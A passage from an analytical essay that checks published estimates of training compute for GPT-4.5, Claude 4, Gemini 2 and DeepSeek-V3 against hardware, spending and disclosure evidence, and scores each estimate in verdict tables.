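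Utilization is the weakest assumption. At the midpoint, the imputed figure would be right only if utilization were just under 10%, which would be very low for a run of this importance. But with the smallest cluster and the shortest run, 21% would be enough, and Denain and Wu use values as low as 15% (for chips with slower connections than the H100). OpenAI's staff also described a difficult start in a recorded discussion of the model's pre-training. They recalled that the projected finish was at one stage about two years away, and that performance rose sharply once they had fixed several problems. If utilization averaged 20% over the whole run, the midpoint would be 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP and the error factor would be 2.1, about average for the method.

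Lower numerical precision would have the opposite effect. OpenAI's launch presentation mentioned work on lower-precision training, and the H100 is faster at 8-bit arithmetic. If the run gained as much speed from this as Denain and Wu's cost formula allows, the midpoint would rise to about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP and the error factor would be 5.5, just outside the interval.

Epoch AI's September newsletter article *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives two other cost figures. The main text puts GPT-4.5 at around $200 million for pre-training and $2 million for post-training. In a footnote, Epoch AI expects the cost to be slightly below that of xAI's Grok 4, at around $500 million. These figures are hard to reconcile, but Epoch AI offered them only as illustrations. At the same rent and utilization as before, $200 million would buy 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and $500 million would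 buy 2.9 × 10^26. A run of 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP would have cost only about $110 million, so Epoch AI's cost figures imply a run nearly twice as large as the one in its list, if not larger.

### Other evidence about the size of the run

Around the time of the release, people who followed data-centre construction expected a run of roughly this size. They believed Goodyear had three buildings with about 100,000 H100s, including about 32,000 in one building. At 40% utilization, that building could produce about 10^26 FLOP in three months, and renting its chips at $2 per chip-hour would cost about $140 million. All three buildings could produce about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in the same time for about $430 million. Some of these projections came after the launch and none included an uncertainty interval, so they are better evidence of the site's capacity than of forecasting skill.

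Before GPT-4.5's release, The Information and The New York Times reported OpenAI's total costs, based on documents that investors saw in September 2024. Epoch AI used these figures, which include $3 billion for training compute that year. A $390 million run would take 13% of that sum and a $110 million run less than 4%. OpenAI could have afforded either, so the budget doesn't help much in choosing between the two estimates.

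OpenAI's staff gave more useful evidence when they discussed clusters. Amin Tootoonchian, the company's chief system architect, said in the pre-training discussion that the compute they needed "was not available as part of one cluster", so they had to train across several. Performing 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP over 122 days at 35% utilization would need only about 17,600 H100s. If the outside counts are right, these would have fitted easily into one Goodyear building, while the midpoint of the hardware estimate would need two.

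Tootoonchian also spoke of "another 10x jump", and the team described each whole number in the GPT series as a hundredfold increase, which would make a half step tenfold. Ten times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP, within 10% of the hardware midpoint. But developers sometimes count efficiency gains as extra compute. If efficiency improved 1.7-fold a year, the lower of Amodei's two rates, it would account for a factor of 2.9 over the two years between the models. Actual FLOP would then have risen about 3.5-fold, to 7.3 × 10^25, which is close to the imputed figure. The remark about a tenfold jump therefore isn't enough by itself to show which estimate is right.

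Interconnects' newsletter article *GPT-4.5* gives the same tenfold estimate, with the caution that it does not come from any released numbers. Interconnects reached it by assuming five times GPT-4's parameters and twice its data. It also guessed that the model had 5 to 7 trillion parameters, about 600 billion of them active. These guesses don't fit together well. The blogger tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, cites reports that GPT-4 had 280 billion active parameters and trained on 13 trillion tokens. Five times 280 billion is 1.4 trillion, more than twice Interconnects' 600 billion. With 600 billion active parameters and 26 trillion tokens, the usual formula gives 9.4 × 10^25 FLOP, a little over four times GPT-4's compute. Matching the hardware midpoint with so few active parameters would take about 64 trillion tokens.

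GPT-4.5's price suggests a large model, but it is only indirect evidence of a large training run. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI charged 15 to 30 times as much for it as for GPT-4o, and had not decided whether to keep offering it to developers in the long term because it was so expensive to run. If GPT-4.5 had only five times as many active parameters as GPT-4o and took 1.7 times the compute, as the imputed figures imply, it must have trained on about a third as many tokens. That would be a strange choice for what OpenAI called its most knowledgeable model. With the same parameter assumption, the hardware midpoint implies about 20% more tokens than GPT-4o. Both results depend on Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4o, which is also imputed.

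In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its base models, including GPT-4.5, as measured before post-training (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next in a text, so a lower loss means better prediction (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5 (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). The test text comes from OpenAI's own codebase, which should keep it out of the training data.

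On this measure, GPT-4.5 was far ahead of its time. It scores about the same as GPT-5.5, while GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 barely differ despite being released almost three years apart (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). GPT-5.5 came out in 2026 and was the first base model that OpenAI had fully retrained since GPT-4.5, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5*. GPT-4.5's lead seems more likely to come from a several-fold increase in compute than from the 1.7-fold increase over GPT-4o that the imputed figures imply.

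The loss record does not include a FLOP figure. Raschka would have liked the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. Without that, there is no way to know how much of GPT-4.5's lead came from better data or methods. Mowshowitz adds that the sample of test text is small and that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into tokens.

The table puts the estimates side by side. The dollar figure is converted at $2.12 per chip-hour and 35% utilization.

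| Basis | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of imputed figure |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores (Epoch AI) | 6.4 × 10^25 | 1 |
| 600 billion active parameters (Interconnects), 26 trillion tokens | 9.4 × 10^25 | 1.5 |
| Hardware, low end | 1.1 × 10^26 | 1.7 |
| $200 million for pre-training (Epoch AI) | 1.2 × 10^26 | 1.8 |
| Ten times GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^26 | 3.3 |
| Hardware, midpoint | 2.3 × 10^26 | 3.6 |
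| All of Goodyear for three months at 40% utilization | 3.1 × 10^26 | 4.8 |
| Hardware, high end | 4.9 × 10^26 | 7.7 |

Several of these rows depend on the same cluster, so they are not independent evidence. Still, the imputed figure is the lowest in the table.

### Why might the test scores have pointed too low?

The imputed figure was too low, which is surprising because improving efficiency should have made it too high. If the hardware midpoint is right, GPT-4.5 needed 3.6 times as much compute as the open reference models would have needed for the same scores.

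A shortfall of less than 7 points on the hardest GPQA questions would be enough to produce this 3.6-fold difference in compute, since a tenfold increase in compute adds about 12 points on those questions. That shortfall is about half the gap between Google's two 2024 versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro.

One popular explanation is that GPT-4.5 had no reasoning training. At the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned that it "isn't a reasoning model and won't crush benchmarks" (*OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big*). Reasoning training has a large effect. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Epoch AI estimates that the new reasoning techniques let developers cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold without losing performance.

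GPT-4.5's lack of reasoning training explains why it disappointed people who compared it with reasoning models. At launch, it did worse than o3-mini, which tmychow describes as 50 times cheaper. But this doesn't explain the error in the imputed figure. The models that Epoch AI used to test its curve, such as Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen-2.5 72B, also lacked this kind of training, so GPT-4.5 was at no disadvantage against them.

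A narrower version of the argument is more plausible. Developers can use ordinary post-training to improve the skills that benchmarks measure, and OpenAI may have done less of this for GPT-4.5 than the open developers did for their models. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 with some new supervision methods, along with fine-tuning and human feedback similar to those used for GPT-4o. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model. If so, an analyst who relied only on coding scores would have concluded that GPT-4.5 took less compute than Sonnet.

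The open reference models' higher ratio of training data to parameters has also been suggested as an explanation, but it should have made the imputed figure too high, not too low. The smaller reference models were trained on far more data for their size. Llama 3 70B was trained on more than 200 tokens per parameter and Llama 3.1 405B on about 39, compared with about 19 for GPT-4.5 if it had 1.4 trillion active parameters and 26 trillion tokens. For any amount of compute, some balance of parameters and tokens gives the best performance. Developers of small models deliberately use more tokens than that, giving up some performance per FLOP, because a small model is cheaper to serve. A better-balanced closed model would score higher for its compute than the curve predicts, so the curve would overestimate its compute.

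The argument works only if GPT-4.5 had too little data for its size. There is some evidence that it did. OpenAI's staff said that data had begun to limit them in some respects with GPT-4.5, whereas compute had been the main constraint before. *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big* also reports that part of the training data came from smaller models. Extra parameters help less when there isn't enough good text to train them on. We don't know how much this hurt GPT-4.5, but its low pretraining loss suggests that the damage was limited, at least on code.

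Saturated benchmarks could also help explain the error, because they can lead an analyst to underestimate a model's compute. On a hypothetical test, a tenfold increase in compute raises the score from 50% to 80%, and the analyst assumes that a perfect model would score 100%. If errors in the questions limit even a perfect model to 94%, a model that scores 90% is much nearer to the top than it appears. With the rest of the curve unchanged, the analyst would underestimate its compute by a factor of 4.6. Epoch AI used the median across several benchmarks, which protects against one bad test but not against several nearly solved ones. MMLU was probably close to saturation for the best models by early 2025, while GPQA was less so. Epoch AI's list includes only the median, so it's hard to say how much saturation affected the estimate.

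The choice of reference models may matter more than any of these. To test whether GPT-4.5 performed as its compute predicted, tmychow fitted a curve to the eight text-only Llama 3 models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Meta released them all within eight months in 2024, so tmychow assumed that efficiency had changed little between them and that differences in score mostly reflected compute. Three rough methods put GPT-4 at 2 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP, so tmychow used 2.5 × 10^25 and multiplied it by ten to estimate GPT-4.5's compute. At 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, GPT-4.5's scores were on or above the Llama trend.

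As a check, tmychow started from GPT-4's scores and added the improvement that the Llama curve predicts for the increase in compute. tmychow also included a fourfold gain in efficiency for each of the two years that had passed, which makes a tenfold increase in FLOP equivalent to about a 160-fold one. The results were very similar.

If GPT-4.5 was on or above the Llama trend at 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, estimating its compute from the Llama curve alone would have given at least that figure. Epoch AI's estimate was about a quarter of it. Epoch's reference group also included more efficient models such as DeepSeek-V2, which lower every estimate. This could plausibly account for most of the gap, though the comparison isn't exact because the two analyses used different sets of benchmarks.

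tmychow's result does not confirm the larger figure, because the tenfold increase was an assumption. Test scores alone can't distinguish a run of 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP at about the efficiency of Llama 3 from one of 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP at about four times that efficiency. A commenter on the post also argued that post-training has become more effective, and perhaps more focused on the benchmarks of interest, which makes it difficult to compare model generations without access to the base models.

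### Can one estimate be used to judge another?

The hardware figure is also an estimate, and it comes from the same organisation. Epoch AI cites no statement from OpenAI that the run took place at Goodyear, and it described its method for analysing the satellite images as "forthcoming". If training spanned several clusters, a count of chips at one site could miss some that were used or include others doing different work.

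The two figures share almost no inputs. The imputed figure comes from test scores and the known compute of open models, and the hardware figure comes from buildings, chips and dates. Shared authorship would be a serious concern if the figures agreed, because analysts may adjust their assumptions until two methods match. But they disagree, so at least one must be substantially wrong. For the hardware midpoint to be 3.6 times too high, the run would have needed, for example, half as many chip-hours as Epoch AI thought and a utilization of about 19%. That is possible, particularly given the difficult start. But an error of a few benchmark points could make the imputed figure wrong by the same factor, and the need for several clusters, the price and the pretraining loss all point to a larger run. The true figure is probably between 1 × 10^26 and 4 × 10^26 FLOP, which would make the imputed figure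 too low by a factor of 1.6 to 6.

On this evidence, simple extrapolation did better than imputation. Doubling GPT-4's compute every six months gives 3 × 10^26 FLOP for GPT-4.5, which is within a factor of 1.3 of the hardware midpoint, and the calculation requires no data on open models beyond what went into the trend. But it helps to know in advance that the model is the developer's largest. The same doubling gives about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP for GPT-4o in May 2024, twice the top of the range that Epoch AI considers likely.

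## How close were the estimates for Claude 4 and Gemini 2?

Google released Gemini 2.0 Pro in February 2025 and the first version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May. Cost estimates for these models are harder to check than those for GPT-4.5, because outsiders have much less evidence about which chips each company used and for how long.

The lack of evidence is typical of the period. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Xiong, Liang and Bommasani, 2025) scored AI developers on how much they publish about their models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training compute was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* lists Claude 4's training compute, duration and hardware as undisclosed.

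### Where the Claude 4 figures come from

Epoch AI started from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it had put at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP using the curve fitted to open models. It reasoned that Sonnet 4 might be a scaled-up version and gave it 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP, about 1.4 times as much. Opus 4 is the larger of the two Claude 4 models, and its figure is three times higher again:

3.6 × 10^25 × 1.4 × 3 ≈ 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP

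Epoch AI labels both Claude 4 figures "speculative" and does not present them as a calculation, so the factors of 1.4 and 3 are only implied by its numbers. Neither factor comes from open models, and the data on Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek affect the result only through the first number.

Any error in the Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimate changes the Opus 4 estimate by the same factor. Amodei's remark about the cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggested that its estimate was too high by a factor of 1.2 to 2.9. With the same multipliers, training Opus 4 would have taken between 5 × 10^25 and 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. If the curve was as wrong about Claude 3.5 Sonnet as it was about DeepSeek-V2, the estimate for Opus 4 would drop to about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, less than the original estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

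The multipliers add their own errors. If the curve is typically off by a factor of 2.2, the step to Sonnet 4 by 1.5 and the step to Opus 4 by 2, and these errors are independent, the combined error is typically a factor of about 3. The stated range for Opus 4, from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP, extends that far below the estimate but only a factor of 1.3 above it. There is no obvious reason for the upper bound to be so much tighter.

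The suggestion that Opus 4 could be comparable in scale to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 probably errs in the other direction. The hardware evidence for GPT-4.5 points to a much larger run than the imputed figure implies, and Epoch AI puts Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, based on training time, available hardware and statements from xAI. If Opus 4 were comparable to those two models, 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP would more likely be too low than too high. But the suggestion was only that it "could" be comparable, and Anthropic has published nothing that would confirm or rule this out.

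### What Anthropic said about Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025 between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 4, cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, according to Anthropic. The figure appears in a correction at the top of *A new generation of AIs*, an article in Ethan Mollick's newsletter One Useful Thing. Mollick had first grouped the model with Grok 3 as one of a new generation trained on more than 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic told him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model, though future models would be much bigger.

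Epoch AI derived its estimate of 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP from the cost remark. At 35% utilization and $2 per chip-hour, a run of this size would cost about $55 million. If "a few tens of millions" means $20 million to $50 million, the same assumptions give 1.2 × 10^25 to 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the estimate may be somewhat high. Cheaper chips or 8-bit arithmetic could easily account for the difference.

The estimate was derived from the remark, so the agreement between them doesn't test it. Open models also played almost no part in the estimate. The statement about FLOP is still useful because it puts an upper limit on a closed model's training compute without any assumption about rental prices or utilization. Developers of closed models rarely provide such a limit.

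The ceiling also gives a rough check on benchmark imputation. One Useful Thing described Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3 as similar on benchmarks. If Grok 3 took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP and Claude 3.7 Sonnet took less than 10^26, their compute differed by a factor of at least 4.6. Imputing compute from test scores would have given both models about the same figure, so at least one estimate would have been wrong by a factor of more than 2. With the point estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead of the ceiling, those factors rise to 13.5 and at least 3.7. Part of the similarity may come from Claude's ability to reason before answering, and such reasoning is a known problem for imputation.

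The remark is less useful for checking the Claude 4 estimates. The estimates for Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 are 1.5 and 4.4 times the estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, respectively. "Much bigger" would fit Opus 4 better, but Anthropic did not say which future models it meant.

### Could Anthropic have afforded Opus 4 at this size?

The estimate for Opus 4 converts into dollars in the same way as the one for Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

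1.5 × 10^26 / (9.89 × 10^14 × 0.35 × 3,600) × $2 ≈ $240 million

This formula uses the peak speed of Nvidia's H100. Anthropic also rents Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, and Stanford CRFM could not establish which provider's hardware trained Opus 4. The price seems reasonable for a mixture of chips, since Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that Anthropic paid $1.50 to $2.50 in 2024 for an hour of computing equivalent to one H100.

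Claude 4's training data included web pages up to March 2025, and the model was released in May. The final training run probably took place sometime between autumn 2024 and spring 2025, so the best comparison is with Anthropic's compute spending from October 2024 to March 2025.

The estimate for the first half of that period relies on press reports. Epoch AI fitted a growth curve to The Information's figures for cloud compute spending, $2.5 billion in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. On that curve, spending reached an annual rate of about $3.6 billion by the end of 2024, which implies roughly $0.8 billion for the last quarter. Anthropic's prospectus gives a firmer figure for the next quarter. The company had revenue of $376 million and spent about $2.51 on compute and infrastructure per dollar of revenue, as Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*, a newsletter article on the filing. That is $0.94 billion,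 which brings the six-month total to about $1.75 billion.

The two sources are consistent. Epoch AI published its fitted rate, equivalent to $0.9 billion a quarter, the month before Anthropic filed the prospectus. The reported total for 2025 also looks sound. According to the research firm Sacra, Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $4.381 billion in the first nine months of that year, which leaves $2.4 billion for the fourth quarter, a plausible continuation of the earlier growth.

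The table shows what runs of different sizes would have cost as a share of the $1.75 billion.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Cost | Share of six months' compute spending |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^25 (low end for Opus 4) | $80 million | 5% |
| 1.5 × 10^26 (point estimate) | $240 million | 14% |
| 2 × 10^26 (high end) | $320 million | 18% |
| 5 × 10^26 | $800 million | 46% |
| 10^27 | $1.6 billion | 92% |

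Anthropic could have afforded any run in the stated range. A run of 10^27 FLOP would have left almost nothing for serving customers, running experiments or training Sonnet 4, which rules out figures of that size under these assumptions. Using 8-bit arithmetic and paying $1.50 per chip-hour would roughly halve every cost in the table. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would then look affordable, but one of 10^27 would still have taken nearly half of all spending.

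The limit is tighter if only R&D compute counts. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's 2025 spending at $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on compute for serving customers, so R&D made up 60% of the total. Both figures come from press reports, and the second is inferred from a projected profit margin. If that share also held in the six months, Anthropic would have spent about $1.05 billion on R&D compute. Opus 4 would have taken 23% of this, and the two Claude 4 models together about 31%.

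Whether 31% is too much depends on how Anthropic divided its compute between experiments and final runs, which it hasn't disclosed for this period. If final runs took only a tenth of R&D compute, as estimated for OpenAI in 2024, the budget would have covered about 6.5 × 10^25 FLOP of final runs, a third of the combined estimate for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. A smaller company might well spend a larger share on final runs, because it has to train a competitive model from a smaller budget. The spending figures therefore rule out a very large run, but they are consistent with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, half that, or twice that.

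Evidence about Anthropic's hardware gives the estimate some support. In late 2024, Anthropic said that Amazon was building it a cluster with more than five times the computing power used to train Anthropic's leading models at the time. Observers of data-centre construction expected the cluster to have about 400,000 Trainium2 chips, equal to some 250,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, so they inferred that Anthropic had been training on the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s. At 40% utilization, 50,000 H100s could perform 1 × 10^26 FLOP in two months and 2 × 10^26 in four. The observers projected that range for Anthropic's current or imminent models, and 5 × 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP for models released in mid to late 2025.

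The first range contains the estimate for Opus 4 and was derived without open-model data. But it was a projection of what the chips could do in a few months, and no one outside Anthropic knows whether Opus 4 was trained on them for that long. If the second range was meant to include a model released in May 2025, it was probably too high, judging by the spending figures.

### What Google has disclosed about Gemini

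Epoch AI declined to impute a training compute figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro, because of efficiency gains, or for Gemini 2.5 Pro, because of its long reasoning. It said only that both probably took more than 10^25 FLOP, because they were built on models at least as capable as Gemini 1.5 Pro and Google had ample hardware.

Even this modest claim depends partly on open models, because the figure for Gemini 1.5 Pro (1.6 × 10^25 FLOP) came from the curve. If efficiency had doubled in the meantime, an equally capable model would have needed only 8 × 10^24 FLOP. The main evidence for the claim about Gemini 2.0 Pro is therefore Google's resources.

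Google has disclosed more about hardware than Anthropic has. According to Google's June 2025 technical report, *Gemini 2.5*, the Gemini 2 family was the first that Google trained on its TPUv5p chips. Training ran on multiple pods of 8,960 chips each, in more than one data centre. The chips spent 93.4% of the run computing, and most of the remaining time went on recovering from hardware failures, which interrupted the run several times an hour. About 4.5% of the computed steps were repeats or rollbacks.

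The 93.4% figure is not utilization, because a busy chip can run far below its peak speed. Google also did not say how many pods it used, how long the run lasted, or by how much it increased the compute for reinforcement learning.

Google explained some of these omissions in its answers to the transparency index, published as Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*. It declined to give a FLOP figure, saying competitors could combine it with other published details to work out its approach. The index would have accepted a compute figure with one significant digit. Google called the cost of the model "highly confidential business information" and gave no reason for withholding the duration. Google wrote its own answers, but the index team wrote Anthropic's entry, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025).

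Google was also late with the documents it did publish. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that delays to the Gemini 2.5 model card and technical report drew scrutiny from British lawmakers, because Google had publicly committed to releasing them.

Even without the missing numbers, the description of the pods gives a rough lower limit for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A TPUv5p has a peak speed of about 4.59 × 10^14 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 35% utilization, one pod running for 90 days performs

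8,960 × 4.59 × 10^14 × 0.35 × 86,400 × 90 ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

"Multiple" pods means at least two, which would perform 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. They would pass 10^25 FLOP after about 40 days, or after 70 days at 20% utilization. Google is unlikely to have trained its flagship model for less time than that, so the disclosure supports the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro took more than 10^25 FLOP, and this reasoning does not rely on open models. Google could have used many more than two pods. Ten would perform 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, and thirty would perform 3.4 × 10^26.

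The same argument doesn't quite apply to Gemini 2.0 Pro, because the technical report covers the smaller Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite but not Pro.

### How large could the Gemini runs have been?

One outside projection for Gemini 2.0 was far higher. When Google launched the model in December 2024, it made clusters of 100,000 newer TPUv6e chips available to customers. Some observers reasoned that Google must have several such clusters of its own, each able to perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in a training run. If Google had connected two or three of them to train Gemini 2.0, the run would have used 6 × 10^26 to 9 × 10^26 FLOP. The observers weren't sure whether a run of that size had produced 2.0 Pro or a larger, unannounced model.

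The projection may have assumed the wrong chip. Google later named the TPUv5p, though that doesn't rule out some use of the newer chip in the projection. A 90-day run of the projected size would need 54 to 80 TPUv5p pods.

An upper limit comes from the total computing power of Google DeepMind, the division that develops Gemini. Epoch AI measures it in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power as a mixed stock. For the end of 2025, it estimated that Google owned 4.98 million, that 69% of these were installed and running, and that DeepMind used 46% of the running chips:

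4.98 million × 0.69 × 0.46 ≈ 1.58 million H100-equivalents

The range is about 1 million to 2.5 million, and Epoch AI thinks only OpenAI may have had more. The main uncertainty is DeepMind's share of Google's compute. Google's finance chief said about half of the company's machine-learning compute served its cloud business in 2025. Epoch AI guessed that DeepMind's work took up 35% of that half, through business use of Gemini, and 57% of the other half. Google's reported spending on shared AI research and some other central costs, $16.76 billion in 2025, suggests an allocation of the same order, but much of that money pays for staff and data.

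At 35% utilization, 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents could perform about 2.7 × 10^27 to 6.9 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days. No Gemini 2 model can have used close to that much, because the chip count includes the chips that serve Gemini to users and run every other DeepMind experiment, and it dates from months after Google finished training these models.

The end of 2024 is a better date for the comparison, because the training data for Gemini 2.5 ended in January 2025. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind had about 420,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, with a range of 214,000 to 775,000. This estimate is less reliable than the later one because Google gave no breakdown for 2024. Epoch AI calls its assumption about DeepMind's share "a fairly unprincipled guess". All of that hardware could have performed about 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days.

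The training run projected for Gemini 2.0 would have taken 53 to 80% of that capacity for three months, which seems too much for one run at a company that was also serving its models to the public. If DeepMind had 775,000, the share would be 29 to 43%, which is high but possible. A run that used a quarter of the central estimate would have come to 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP.

The evidence is consistent with training compute of about 2 × 10^25 to 1 × 10^27 FLOP for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a fiftyfold range. A figure between 1 × 10^26 and 4 × 10^26 seems most likely, given what rivals were doing with similar resources, but Google has disclosed nothing to confirm this. For Gemini 2.0 Pro, the upper limit is about the same and the lower one is less certain.

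### Verdicts

None of the published estimates is contradicted, mainly because the companies have disclosed so little that only a very large error would be visible.

| Model | Claim (FLOP) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10^25 | Supported, but by the remark it was derived from |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.0 × 10^25 | Unscoreable: no evidence specific to this model |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Unscoreable: affordable, but so are half and twice as much |
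| Gemini 2.0 Pro | Above 10^25 | Unscoreable: likely, given Google's resources, but the technical report omits this model |
| Gemini 2.0 (outside projection) | 6 × 10^26 to 9 × 10^26 | Unscoreable: probably too high for DeepMind's capacity |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Above 10^25 | Supported: two pods would pass this in about 40 days |

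## Did efficiency gains in open models make closed models cheaper to train?

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its open model V3 in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* reports that training took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, or $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. American companies had spent several times as much on comparable models, and within weeks people were using DeepSeek's figure to forecast what those companies would spend next.

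### What the $5.576 million covers

V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The chip-hours are consistent with this. At the H800's peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic, 2.788 million hours would yield 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, so the run achieved about 33% of the peak. DeepSeek did much of the work in 8-bit arithmetic, which has twice the peak speed, and the run achieved about 17% of that higher peak.

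Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released five months earlier, took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, 11.5 times as much as DeepSeek-V3. At 35% utilization and $2 per chip-hour, that training would cost about $61 million. Almost all of the difference in compute comes from V3's mixture-of-experts design. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, 11 times as many as V3 uses, and the two models trained on nearly the same number of tokens.

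According to DeepSeek's report, its dollar figure for the V3 run leaves out earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The figure also excludes salaries, and it is based on rental prices, so it doesn't show what DeepSeek paid for its chips. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei cited an unconfirmed report that the company had 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, worth about $1 billion. That would be about 180 times the stated cost of the V3 run.

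Many comparisons at the time set V3's $5.6 million against an American lab's whole budget, which covers far more than one training run. V3 was roughly 4 to 11 times cheaper than Llama 3.1 405B or Claude 3.5 Sonnet (which Amodei said cost a "few $10M's").

### The forecasts of January 2025

DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, on 20 January 2025. A week later Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a day, erasing about $590 billion in market value, a record one-day loss at the time. Investors seem to have concluded that cheaper training would mean fewer chip sales.

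Few people published this view as a scorable forecast. Jeffrey Emanuel, a former hedge-fund analyst, came closest in *The Short Case for Nvidia Stock* (2025), which appeared two days before the fall. He put DeepSeek's efficiency gain at around 45-fold and suggested that the industry had bought far more computing power than it needed, but he did not say how far training budgets would fall or by when.

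By contrast, Amodei said on 29 January that he expected companies to put their savings from efficiency gains into stronger models and to keep raising their spending. He guessed that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year.

Amodei was right that budgets would rise. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense nearly quadrupled between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Investors who sold Nvidia because they expected laboratories to need fewer chips soon were wrong about the direction of demand.

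GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI considers this part of a broader slowdown in the growth of training compute. Laboratories put their limited training compute into post-training first because it had been only a small part of total training compute and scaling it up brought large gains.

In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that people tend to overestimate the compute used to train the company's models, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had each taken less than 10^26 FLOP, and in many cases far less. He later clarified that this includes post-training, as backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that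 "most" does not rule out the largest models, Mythos and Fable, having taken more.

At $2 per chip-hour and 35% utilization, 10^26 FLOP costs about $160 million. This is an upper limit for the typical 2026 Claude model, which may have cost much less. So Anthropic's spending on compute rose several-fold while most of its final runs stayed below a level that GPT-4.5 had probably passed in 2024. Amodei's forecast that companies would spend their savings seems to have held for Anthropic as a whole, but the money can't have gone mainly into larger final runs of the models McCandlish described.

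The disclosure also makes Epoch AI's estimate for Claude Opus 4 look high. If Opus 4 took 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP to train in 2025, it took more than most later Claude models. GPT-4.5 shows that a model can take more compute than its successors, but the lower half of Epoch AI's range (5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26) now seems more likely than the upper half.

### Amodei's prediction for 2026–2027

In the same essay, Amodei predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would require millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He was sure that several American companies would have the chips.

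The part of Amodei's prediction about resources has held up so far. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind alone was using about 1.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Anthropic's compute spending reached nearly $10 billion in a single quarter of 2026. Both figures are company-wide totals. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would need only about 37,000 H100s for 90 days, so if Amodei meant that training one such model would take millions of chips, the Claude models released so far provide little support for his prediction.

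The part about ability remains open until the end of 2027. OpenAI reports that one of its 2026 models began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, but "almost all things" is a much broader standard.

### Did the savings come from open models?

Closed models of a given ability have become cheaper to train, but there is little evidence that open models were the cause. DeepSeek published its methods, so any laboratory could adopt them, but no closed developer has said how much it saved by doing so. Amodei considered V3 to be in line with a decline in costs that American companies were already achieving, though as the head of a competitor he had an interest in saying so.

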